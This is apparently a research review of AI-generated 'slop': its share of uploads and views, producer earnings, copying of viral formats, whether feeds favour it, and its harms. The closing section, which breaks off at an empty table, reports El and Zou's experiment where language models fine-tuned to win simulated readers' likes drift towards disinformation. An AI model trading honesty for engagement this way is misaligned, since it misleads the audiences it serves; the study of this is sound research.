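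The total more than doubled in a year, which works out to between 125 and 250 new sites a month. NewsGuard now puts the rate at 300 to 500. The farms may be multiplying faster, but a new automated detector would also find more of the ones that already existed. The count doesn't measure readership, since every site counts equally regardless of how many visitors it has.

The AI-generated share of search results is closer to a share of recommendations. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* found a similar share for search pages in general. Pages with more than half AI text made up 12% of results, and purely AI-generated pages made up about 3%, or 8% in commerce. Google's results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so these figures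 understate how well new AI articles do against new human ones. The pattern may be changing in chatbots that search the web. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports that AI systems increasingly draw on AI-written material for their answers.

### What the gaps between the shares imply

| Where and when | Share of uploads | Share of recommendations | Share of plays or views |
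|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2026 (Deezer) | over 50% at the June peak | near zero, by policy | 1–3%, mostly fraudulent |
| Apple Music, April 2026 (AppleInsider, 9to5Mac) | over a third | no figure | below 0.5% |
| YouTube Shorts, October 2025 (Kapwing) | no figure | 21% on one new account | no figure |
| TikTok search, June 2025 (Stanusch and colleagues) | no figure | about 25% for 13 hashtags | no figure |
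| English web articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | 50% | 14% of articles ranking in Google, in an earlier study | no figure |

Where both figures exist, AI material's share of views is far below its share of uploads, even after a generous allowance for older music. If platforms strongly amplified material because it was AI-generated, its share of views would be the higher of the two. Among articles, AI material similarly makes up half of uploads but only 14% of search results. That gives an *r* of about 0.16 for appearances in search, though Google does not rank pages the way a social feed does.

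Producers have kept uploading AI material despite its low reach. AI music made up 28% of uploads to Deezer in September 2025, and its share has nearly doubled since. Tracks cost almost nothing to make, and fraudsters generate the plays for their own tracks, so they don't need real listeners. The AI share of articles has levelled off at half but has not fallen. Graphite suspects that it stopped growing because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search.

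A low average can also include a few very successful items. An *r* of 0.16 for AI items as a whole would result if one item in a thousand had 50 times the ordinary reach and the rest had 0.11 times. Three Minutes Wisdom's videos may be among those rare hits, which are the items other producers copy.

Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users sent AI posts to other people about 1.15 times as often as other posts, but AI posts did not rank noticeably higher or lower in the search results. The comparison covered only posts that had already reached the top 30, so it leaves out the AI posts that nobody saw.

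Without an upload figure, it is unclear whether YouTube favors AI-generated Shorts. If they make up 5% of new Shorts and 21% of a feed, the average AI-generated Short gets about five times the exposure of other Shorts. If they make up half of new Shorts, it gets about a quarter of the exposure of others in the same feed. Kapwing concedes that only Google can say whether the algorithm or the number of uploads explains the AI-generated videos in its test account's feed.

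## Who produces AI slop, what does it pay and how are successes copied?

Those who make AI slop for money include students and office workers who post from home in the evenings, as well as companies that hire actors and run dozens of channels. They count on a few hits to cover the cost of everything else they post.

### The Facebook Pages of 2023 and 2024

DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers, and the images had received hundreds of millions of exposures in total. Facebook publishes view counts only for the 20 most-viewed posts of each quarter. In the third quarter of 2023, one of those was an AI-generated image of a kitchen, which a former cooking Page called Cafehailee had posted and which received 40 million views. Images of Jesus appeared on 13 of the Pages, compared with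 43 for houses and cabins.

DiResta and Goldstein found many of the Pages through captions that operators had copied from one another. A Page would post an AI-generated image of a cake with the caption "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks", and a search for the phrase turned it up elsewhere. Posts containing it drew more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024. The researchers also followed links between Pages that shared owners or material, took leads from Facebook groups that hunt for AI images, and noted what appeared in their own feeds. They recognised the images by mistakes, such as a third hand, and by long runs of pictures in one style. This method works best on careless operators, because those who discarded images with obvious mistakes or mixed in enough real photographs could escape notice.

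DiResta and Goldstein classed a Page as spam if it posted low-quality or stolen material at a high rate and either lured people to an outside website or gained followers in suspicious ways, for example from fake accounts. Scam Pages deceived people more directly, by selling products that didn't exist, giving a false name or address, or stealing or buying control of a Page. The remaining operators, whom they call "other creators", also posted AI images at a high rate without disclosing that they were AI-generated, but showed no clear sign of manipulation. DiResta and Goldstein don't report how many Pages fell into each group.

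Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and the old names often referred to a different subject. Rock the Nation USA, the Page of a touring band, had about 9,400 followers when it became "Life Nature" in late December 2023. It gained some 300,000 more within about a week and began posting AI images. The band's booking agent told a reporter that someone had hacked the Page.

404 Media found creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who were earning bonuses from Facebook itself. A Hindi-language YouTube instructor who tells viewers to imitate successful pages showed them a picture of a skeletal man covered in bugs, which had 700 likes, and estimated that it had earned $100. At his own rate of $100 per thousand likes, it would have earned $70, and people who teach this business have an incentive to overstate what it pays.

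Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, a summary of the same investigation, reports earnings from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per post. On a podcast, one producer showed an earnings page that listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves, which the interviewer said was more than many people earn in a month. Accounts that posted consistently could be invited to the bonus programme, which gave beginners a reason to post heavily before they had earned anything. They could buy guides on the online marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and Telegram channels supplied simple English prompts for people who didn't want to write their own.

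### What the work pays

Because creator payments depend on engagement, a platform can pay for a video it would rather not host. YouTube tried to narrow eligibility for payment in July 2025 by excluding "inauthentic" mass-produced videos. But producers who follow the rules, or break them without being caught, earn on the same terms as anyone else.

YouTube's advertising rates depend heavily on where the viewers live. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) reports rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. Creators receive only part of what advertisers pay, but the difference still gives producers in Pakistan good reason to make videos for Americans. The instructor on YouTube made this point about a page of AI-generated houses shaped like roosters and giraffes, whose visitors came mainly from America.

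Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes cartoons about a kitten and its muscular father. He told NPR that he earned $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expects after graduating, according to MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*. He makes one or two clips a day, each taking one or two hours. That would be roughly $145 to $290 per clip, though older clips presumably brought in some of the money. He credits that month's income to adding "Italian brainrot", a set of popular AI-generated characters, to his videos. Garilao enjoys the work and thinks up the dialogue himself.

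Others report smaller sums. *Making cash off ‘AI slop’* (Harwell, 2025) describes an Idaho loan officer who followed his first viral video with 91 more videos in two weeks and earns about $5,000 a month from TikTok. A student in Florida made $886 in four days from a video of a fake influencer eating glass fruit. In China, the researcher Jiaru Tang interviewed people who spent two or three hours a night on AI videos after their day jobs. A few made $2,000 to $3,000 a month.

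Views can also pay almost nothing. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated news report of a coup in Paris. It got 12 million views on Facebook and led President Macron to ask Meta to remove it, which Meta did not do. The video earned its maker €7, according to Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics. Platforms have long excluded dozens of countries from their payment programmes, and some creators in those countries advise using software that hides their location to open accounts in Europe or North America. A marketing business called Affiliate Network paid makers of AI videos about $2 per thousand views, according to a New York Times article quoted in the forum post *AI Slop*. At that rate, the coup video would have earned about $24,000.

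Selling a product can pay far more than advertising. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a creator from New Zealand who copied a script from another TikTok account, changed it to promote a "Nigerian secret" for the liver, and had an AI-generated woman deliver it from a stage. The video got 1.3 million views and, he says, earned him $67,420 in commission on Rosabella supplements, or about $52 per thousand views. He favours elderly-looking AI presenters because the buyers are older and find them credible.

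A competitor, Humann, is suing Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands. Humann alleges that Rosabella coached creators in a private chat group and that the resulting videos used invented doctors to make unfounded health claims. Ambrosia replies that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what the creators did. The court has not yet ruled on this, but a job advertisement on Rosabella's LinkedIn page asked for ten AI videos a day that followed "preset scripts and styles".

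Many producers also sell lessons. The Florida student charges about 70 subscribers $29 a month for video-making guides, which brings in roughly $2,000 a month whether or not any video goes viral. The teenager in Burkina Faso began offering coaching at about €10 an hour, so a single lesson would earn him more than the coup video had. Another seller of prompts, whom Tang and Wikström interviewed, had six TikTok accounts with over 100,000 followers each and earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in July 2024, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. The lessons spread working formulas to more people, and the teachers' own earnings serve as advertising.

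### How producers copy a success

Fake news channels on YouTube provide some of the most detailed evidence of copying. In August 2026, Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* described channels that invent economic collapse in states run by Democrats. In January President Trump had shared two clips from one of them that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. Other videos announced that Ford and GM were closing car plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

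Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced one video network to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate who had previously run a stock-picking channel. People close to Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had privately wondered if a foreign power was responsible. Tani worked with Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made material. The network's videos had more than 45 million views and featured "ghost creators", real people who read scripts that AI appeared to have written. Riddance thinks the network used human presenters to avoid YouTube's AI labels. One presenter confirmed that he was a hired spokesman and named Chan's company Casgains as the broker.

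Producers of AI slop usually decide what to copy by watching what already spreads. Producers in China "benchmark" viral videos, according to ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), which summarises fieldwork by Tang, Wikström and colleagues between 2023 and 2025. A creator in Phoenix told Harwell that he began by putting viral Instagram clips into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and prompting it to turn them into something new. His first hit got 30 million views. Court cases and police bodycam footage were popular on YouTube before producers began making AI versions. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* found 24 channels devoted entirely or mainly to these versions, with over 1.7 billion views.

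The producer then works out a formula. In the ghost-creator network, a typical title began with a Democratic politician's name, followed by a verb in capitals and some bad news. One video claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, although nothing in it supported this. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and ten channels used the same piece of music.

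Once producers have a formula, they can make variants quickly, because a new video needs only a different politician and a different company. The Facebook Pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied posted variants in batches. A Page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of artistically arranged sushi. The producers in China test a format before they mass-produce it, and a typical producer can make more than 50 videos a week.

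Next, the producer posts from many accounts. Chan wrote in April that he had more than 106 YouTube channels and wanted 300 by May. In March 2026, DFRLab, which investigates online manipulation, published *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*. The report examined 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port. Some videos on one channel still carried another channel's branding. Having many accounts also protects the producer against removals. Chan said he lost 95% of his channels in January, but that no single problem could bring the business down.

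Finally, producers drop what fails. Before the coup video, the teenager in Burkina Faso had tried motivational clips and videos of a man turning into a snake and whales raining from the sky. He then made fake breaking news about a coup in Benin and reused the format for France. A ghost creator called "Felmon" hosted an anti-Trump channel that stopped posting in May as fewer of its videos became popular. A few weeks later he was attacking Democrats daily on New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel. Chan denies any connection with New York Reports, so Felmon may have found another employer.

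The channels DFRLab studied switched their coverage together from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. Eight of the channels also stopped and resumed posting at the same time. DFRLab thinks the operators were testing which conflicts drew the most engagement. Ordinary news channels also follow events, so the changes of subject alone are weak evidence of testing. The simultaneous pauses are better evidence that one operator controlled the channels, but they don't show why the subjects changed.

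Chan says that his company accepts no political money and employs more than 50 people, who manage all its videos. After the report appeared, he presented himself as a man exposing "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). YouTube closed 20 channels for spam. An internal dashboard labelled several of the network's channels "anti-Dem", which is consistent with either a financial motive or a conservative political one. It also showed that 85% of one channel's audience was American and 80% was over 55. Advertisers pay well to reach Americans, so either motive could have led to much the same videos.

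### Why a few hits can pay for many failures

The creator in Phoenix pays $7.50 to generate a ten-second clip, and Affiliate Network pays $2 per thousand views. Suppose a producer makes 100 videos at that cost per video and is paid at that rate. If one video is a hit with 500,000 views and the other 99 earn nothing, the producer spends $750 and earns $1,000, for a profit of $250. The hit rate and the size of the hit are illustrative assumptions.

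The producer breaks even when

hit rate = cost per video ÷ earnings per hit

In this example that is 0.75%, or one hit in 133 videos. The table shows how the figure changes with cost and pay if a hit still gets 500,000 views.

| Type of video | Cost per video | Pay per 1,000 views | Hits needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clip | $7.50 | $2 | 1 in 133 |
| AI clip at a tenth of the cost | $0.75 | $2 | 1 in 1,333 |
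| AI clip at a quarter of the pay | $7.50 | $0.50 | 1 in 33 |
| AI script read by an actor | $26 | $2 | 1 in 38 |
| AI clip selling a product | $7.50 | $52 | about 1 in 3,500 |
| Conventional video | $500 | $2 | 1 in 2 |

The $26 comes from an advertisement for presenters on Chan's channels and leaves out editing and other costs. The $52 comes from the New Zealander's liver video, which was exceptional even by his own account of his business, so typical sales videos would need to be hits more often than the table shows. The $500 is an assumption. A filmmaker who spends that much on each video loses money if more than half of them fail, while a maker of AI clips can still profit if 99 in 100 fail.

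Copying is profitable because it can raise the hit rate. If imitating last week's success raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the profit on 100 videos rises from $250 to $1,250. The advantage may be brief, since some trends that Chinese producers chase are over in three or four days.

Posting more videos makes a loss less likely, though the average profit per video stays the same. At a hit rate of 1%, someone who posts 100 videos has a 37% chance of getting no hits and losing the whole $750. With 1,000 videos the chance of losing money is about 22%, and with 10,000 it is below 1%. A company with a hundred channels therefore has a much steadier business than a beginner with one. This assumes that each video succeeds or fails independently, but a purge such as the one that removed 95% of Chan's channels can end the income from many hits on the same day.

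The example also leaves out the value of the producer's time. If each video takes an hour and that hour is worth $10, the $250 profit becomes a $750 loss. Slop therefore makes the most sense for people who have few better-paid options or can automate nearly all of the work. Fees for AI tools can also use up much of the income. Harwell reports that the creator in Phoenix budgets about $100 a day for these tools, and that an Arizona creator known for a video of a kangaroo at an airport, apparently the same man, made $15,000 in commissions over three months. At $100 a day, the tools would have cost about $9,000 over that period.

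### The missing failures

The hit rate matters most in this calculation, but none of these cases shows what it is. Reporters and researchers noticed these producers because some of their content had spread or they were advertising their success.

Luck alone would create impressive examples. If 1,000 equally skilled beginners each posted 100 videos under the assumptions above, about 366 would have no hit and lose their $750. About 18 would have four or more hits and make at least $3,250. Those 18 would have large followings, persuasive screenshots of their earnings and perhaps a course to sell, and a journalist looking for successful slop makers would find them first.

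The evidence includes some failures. Semafor found that many of the channels about collapsing Democratic states got little traffic and soon went quiet. In DFRLab's network, one channel accounted for more than half of the views, while another had 13 subscribers. The network's total of over 1.8 billion views covers each channel's entire history. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that operators repurposed the older accounts in 2025, so some of the views may come from videos posted before then.

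Evidence about income is weaker than evidence about views. Most of the income figures come from the producers themselves. Kapwing's estimates that the biggest AI channels earn millions of dollars are based on view counts, and would be right only if YouTube pays those channels. DFRLab saw advertisements on videos from the network it studied but could not tell whether the operators received any of the money. A collection of hits also cannot show whether the ranking favoured them over comparable human-made videos. Measuring the hit rate would require a sample of all the accounts that began posting AI videos in a given month, including those whose owners gave up after a week.

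## Do real feeds favour the worse outputs, and what harm follows?

One AI-generated picture that DiResta and Goldstein found on Facebook had 1.4 million engagements. It clearly did well, but nobody knows how a real photograph of the same subject would have done on the same Page that week.

A proper test would show AI-made and human-made posts on similar subjects, from accounts of similar size, in two feeds, one ranked by engagement and the other in a neutral order, such as newest first. It would also need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as whether each post is true or whether viewers say afterwards that they want more like it.

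No published study seems to combine all of this. Existing studies cover parts of it and bear on different claims. One claim is that feeds favour provocative posts, whoever made them, and another is that feeds favour AI-made posts over human-made ones. Both could be true even if feeds don't favour the worst AI-made posts, which is the claim that matters most for the feedback loop.

### Provocative posts

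The evidence is best for the first claim. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement ranking with 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them little room to select favourable results.

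Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left people feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

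Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, a measure of quality that most such studies lack. Participants rated the tweets selected by engagement ranking very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but rated the political ones lower (0.18). By users' own standards, engagement ranking selected political tweets poorly and other tweets probably reasonably well.

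The chronological feed contained only posts from accounts the person followed, so the comparison mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of adding strangers' posts. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit was also a snapshot, so it could not show how authors adapt to the ranking. If authors had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded anger, the chronological feed would have contained those tweets too, and the audit would have understated the ranking's effect.

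A later audit of the same platform, by then called X, found a similar pattern. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 automated accounts in 2024 and compared the recommended feed with the chronological one. The recommended feed showed 14.2% more political content. Accounts posing as left-leaning users saw 36.9% more polarising content. Right-leaning content rose by 22% to 25% for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Personal engagement predictions do not easily explain this on their own, since they should have differed between the two groups.

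Both audits studied only X's feed, and neither separated AI-generated posts from the rest. The platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together reported negative correlations between engagement and quality at other companies, so the pattern is probably not unique to X.

### AI-made posts against human-made ones

According to Li and Banks, Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, said in an interview that the platform's ranking treats AI slop the same as human-made material. Even if that is right, AI-made posts would spread further if people reacted to them more, and studies disagree on whether people do.

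The best evidence that real feeds favour the worse outputs comes from Community Notes, a system in which users of X write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once raters with different viewpoints agree that it is helpful. For *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to analyse the notes and found that 6,024 of the posts, about 7%, contained AI-generated material.

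The AI-generated posts averaged 40% more views than the other misleading posts, a relative reach of 1.4. They also more often included pictures or video and more often dealt with entertainment. After adjusting for subject, tone, type of media, size of account and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues estimated the advantage at 12% for views, 16% for reposts and 19% for likes.

Even a small advantage can matter if producers copy what spreads. If each month's output matched the previous month's share of views, a kind of post with a relative reach of 1.4 would grow from 1% of output to more than half in 14 months. At a relative reach of 1.12, that would take 41 months, long enough for audiences, rankings and the models to change.

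*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined the 1% of flagged posts with the most likes, reposts and replies in each month of a partly overlapping set of Community Notes data that runs to January 2026. AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common in this group as among all flagged image posts, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. Genuine pictures and videos with misleading captions were slightly under-represented. The AI-generated posts drew mostly likes, while the miscaptioned ones drew relatively more replies and reposts. The monthly figures vary widely because the top 1% contains only about 10 to 20 image posts in a typical month.

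Both studies include only posts that somebody noticed and corrected, so they miss AI-generated fakes that went unnoticed. This could exaggerate AI's advantage. Chrysidis and colleagues report that AI-generated videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9 to 10 hours for other misleading videos. If AI fakes are harder to spot, the ones that contributors catch may be those that had already spread widely. The comparison is also with other misleading posts, so it doesn't show how AI-made posts fare against ordinary, accurate ones.

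On the blogging site Medium, articles classed as AI-generated get fewer likes and comments. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared 16,600 articles, half classed by a detector as AI-generated and half as human-written. The AI-generated group averaged 69 likes and 4 comments, against 128 and 7 for the human-written group. The gap in likes appeared both among authors with up to 1,000 followers (49 against 79) and among those with more than 5,000 (127 against 212), so it probably isn't just because authors with small followings tend to rely more on AI.

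On Reddit, AI-generated and human comments usually receive similar votes. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, compared votes on long comments in 102 combinations of forum and month between 2022 and 2024. They found no consistent difference in 76 of them between human comments and those their detector classed as AI-generated. The AI comments did better in 25. Ten of those 25 came from a relationship advice forum, where the chance that a random AI comment outscored a random human one was on average 28 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Human comments did better in only one case, a world news forum in June 2023.

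La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they matched comments only by forum and month. The AI comments were also longer, so readers may simply have rewarded length. Seven of the cases came mainly from a forum for teenagers, starting in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The early comments that the detector flagged there were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to primitive text generators, but a detector might also flag comments from people pasting the same joke many times.

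*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, the median AI-generated work had more views than the median human one. But human works had 33% more views at the 90th percentile and three times as many at the 99th. The pattern on X was the opposite, with AI-generated fakes most over-represented at the top.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they can hold the account and the audience fixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people responded to donation appeals written by humans or by language models. The AI-written appeals scored 0.65 on the study's measure of engagement, and the human-written ones scored 0.34. When the appeals were tailored to the reader, the scores were 0.68 and 0.43. *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* similarly reports that posts by OpenAI's GPT-4 got more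 engagement than human-written ones in a study that drew on tweets by Fortune 500 companies. These results concern competent writing for a serious purpose. If AI-made posts spread because people find them clearer or warmer, a feed can favour them without favouring worse content.

People engage less with posts they know are AI-made. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) examined TikTok posts before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated material. Across 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Carney and colleagues concluded from eight experiments that viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had put in less effort. Concern about quality did not explain the drop. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School also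 found that identical posts drew less engagement when labelled as AI-generated. Creators who leave their AI posts unlabelled, as many on TikTok do, avoid this drop in engagement.

Together, these studies do not show that feeds generally favour AI-made posts. AI-generated fakes seem to have a modest advantage over other misleading posts on X, but AI articles have a clear disadvantage on Medium. Elsewhere, the result depends on the forum, the format and whether anyone notices that the content is AI-made.

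### The worst of the AI-made posts

Very little research compares good and bad AI outputs with each other, and what there is uses different meanings of "bad".

*TWIGMA* (Chen, 2023) comes closest to testing whether strange images get more engagement. It covers more than 800,000 AI-generated images posted on Twitter between January 2021 and March 2023. Images that looked less like natural photographs tended to get more likes, which is consistent with the increasingly absurd Jesus pictures on Facebook. But unnatural images are not necessarily poor ones, and over the same period users shifted from simple landscapes and animals towards intricate portraits.

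*AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024) found no significant link between the aesthetic quality of paintings on TikTok and how much people interacted with them. This suggests that, if "worst" means ugly, the feed neither favours nor penalises the worst pictures much. In the bell-curve model, the correlation ρ would be close to zero. The result covers human paintings as well, and some fairly crude human ones drew warm support from viewers who enjoyed watching the artist improve. AI paintings rarely got such encouragement, and their videos attracted a higher rate of negative comments.

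If "worse" means more harmful, there is some evidence against the claim that feeds favour worse outputs. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how much damage each misleading post could do if people believed it. Posts rated medium or high got fewer likes and views than those rated low, although they got more reposts. More believable posts also got fewer likes and views. Human coders mostly agreed with the model's ratings when they compared pairs of posts. However, these results cover all misleading posts, and the study doesn't report them separately for AI-generated ones. The AI-generated posts were less believable on average, with 77% rated low for believability compared with 62% of the others. Many of the AI fakes that went viral may therefore have fooled few people.

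*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a test on one social media platform. The researchers identified creators who posted excessive amounts of AI material, exempted those with high engagement, and had the feed show the rest less often to new and infrequent users. After six weeks, views by infrequent users were 0.21% higher than in the comparison group. This suggests that the ranking had been showing these creators slightly too often, even for the purpose of increasing engagement. But the test excluded the popular AI creators, who are the ones other producers copy.

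None of this shows that engagement ranking favours false, deceptive or worthless AI outputs over better ones. The claim remains plausible because provocative posts do well and there is no obvious reason AI-made ones would be different. A direct test would have people judge a random sample of AI-made uploads without seeing how popular they were.

### False beliefs and lost money

Exposure to false AI-made material is easy to document. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a Guardian report that people viewed fake anti-Labour videos from AI channels on YouTube 1.2 billion times in 2025. We don't know how many viewers believed them. One person can account for many views, and some viewers will have recognised the fakes or watched for fun.

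Many Facebook commenters congratulated the supposed makers of cakes and carvings shown in AI-generated images. Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that many users did not realise the images were AI-generated, though some posted warnings to others. This mistake does little harm in itself, but it may help an operator find people who will believe more harmful falsehoods.

Recognising AI text doesn't necessarily protect people from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave people AI-written arguments about policies such as importing drugs or paying college athletes, and told some of them that an AI model was the author. The label did not make the arguments less persuasive. Because the policies were unfamiliar, the experiment shows that AI text can influence opinions, but not that slop spreads false beliefs.

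Lasting effects are harder to find. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after each tweet. They cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards their political opponents between two weeks and three months later. But this kind of experiment changes what some users see while everyone else keeps posting as before, so it would miss any harm that comes from rankings changing what people produce, the part of the loop that generative AI speeds up.

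There are reported cases of harm from scams, but no estimate of the total. DiResta and Goldstein did not measure how much victims lost to the scam Pages on Facebook. The New Zealand creator says he earned $67,420 in commission from one supplement video. Its buyers probably spent at least that much, since a commission is normally only part of the price, but how much they lost depends on whether the product helped them. The Reddit user's parents, who reportedly gave up prescribed treatment after seeing AI-generated advertisements, may have suffered worse than a financial loss, but this is a single unverified account.

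### Human creators and trust

Human creators, including some of the most successful, fear losing their audience. Li and Banks note that the YouTube star MrBeast has worried publicly about AI replicas undermining his livelihood. Measurements of actual losses are scarce. In the Pixiv study, the most popular human works still have far larger audiences than the most popular AI ones. Less prominent artists have more reason to worry, because AI works get more views than human ones in the middle of the popularity range. But this comparison cannot show how many views human artists would have had without AI, since some of the people who looked at the AI pictures might not have looked at human work instead.

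If a music streaming service divides a fixed pool of royalties according to plays, and AI tracks get 1% to 3% of plays, as they do on Deezer, other musicians lose at most 1% to 3% of the pool. They lose less if the service refuses to pay for fraudulent plays. Losses could still be serious in any genre where AI tracks are concentrated, possibly background music.

Trust has been easier to study in experiments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed the same kind of text to a representative sample of British adults and labelled it as AI-generated for half of them. The label made people think the text less accurate but had few wider effects. In Germany, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found that people who had seen labelled AI images judged unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth the size of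 the label's effect on labelled images. It would be harmful where the unlabelled images are also AI-made.

Suspicion of AI use can also hurt people who don't use AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which people trusted profiles less when they suspected that AI had written them, even though humans had written all of them. If feeds fill with convincing fakes, honest creators may therefore lose credibility even if nobody copies their work or takes their audience.

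A less obvious harm is that seeing AI-generated faces may make people judge real people more harshly. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters gave AI-generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for photographs of real people. Participants who first saw AI-generated faces then gave the same real job candidates lower evaluations than participants who first saw real faces. Retouched photographs had no clear effect. The experiment did not use a social media feed, but people who scroll past hundreds of idealised faces could be making the same comparison.

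### Entertainment that viewers choose

Many people seem to enjoy AI slop, and most of it probably does them no harm. In one AI-generated video, a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring, but his partner leaves him for a wealthy white cat. Li and Banks report that it had 186.5 million views. Even among posts that users of X flagged as misleading, AI posts were more often about entertainment than other posts were (19% compared with 10%) and less often about health (4% compared with 11%). Kommers and colleagues add that people can use material that critics consider inferior to express feelings and ideas that matter to them.

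Some of the best evidence for this defence comes from Pixiv, where AI works had more bookmarks than human works at the median and at the 75th and 90th percentiles. Bookmarking a picture is a deliberate choice, so it is better evidence of liking than a pause in scrolling. People also visit Pixiv to look at art, whereas they may visit Facebook for news of their friends.

Critics can reply that what people engage with can differ from what they want on reflection. The Twitter audit supports them for political tweets. Its participants said they wanted the political tweets selected by engagement ranking less than those in the chronological feed, even though engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform in the company's own tests, which Milli and colleagues cite.

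*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) found a similar gap in a social media experiment with 680 participants. According to the summary in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, giving people AI tools increased engagement and the amount they wrote but lowered the perceived quality and authenticity of the discussion. Some of the extra engagement was by design, because the researchers had instructed one of the tools to encourage users to like and comment.

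The preferences people state on reflection are also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues selected the tweets that each person had said they wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Viewers may also say they want documentaries and then be happy watching cat videos. Twitter's ranking differed widely from people's stated preferences on political tweets, but people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so it would be a mistake to assume that they secretly dislike whatever they watch. A survey that asked viewers of AI-generated videos whether they wanted more of them, some time after they had stopped scrolling, would be a much better guide than either view counts or critics.

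## What happens to models trained on what audiences reward?

Pictures like Shrimp Jesus can fill a feed without any change to the model that generates them, but audience reactions can also change the models. Sometimes a developer deliberately trains a model to produce whatever people click on or like. Popular outputs can also end up in a later training set without anyone planning it, which makes the next model more likely to produce similar ones.

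### Tuning a model to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for popularity makes models less honest. They had two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters each), write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For the posts, they told the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

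For each article, the model wrote two posts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 different readers, each of whom read both posts and chose one to like. El and Zou kept the post that most readers chose and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on this small set of winning posts. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict each simulated reader's thoughts on the two posts. They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles.

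The table shows the results for social media posts. The win rate is how often the simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to one the same model wrote before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model and training | Win rate | "Disinformation" before | "Disinformation" after |
|---|---|---|---|
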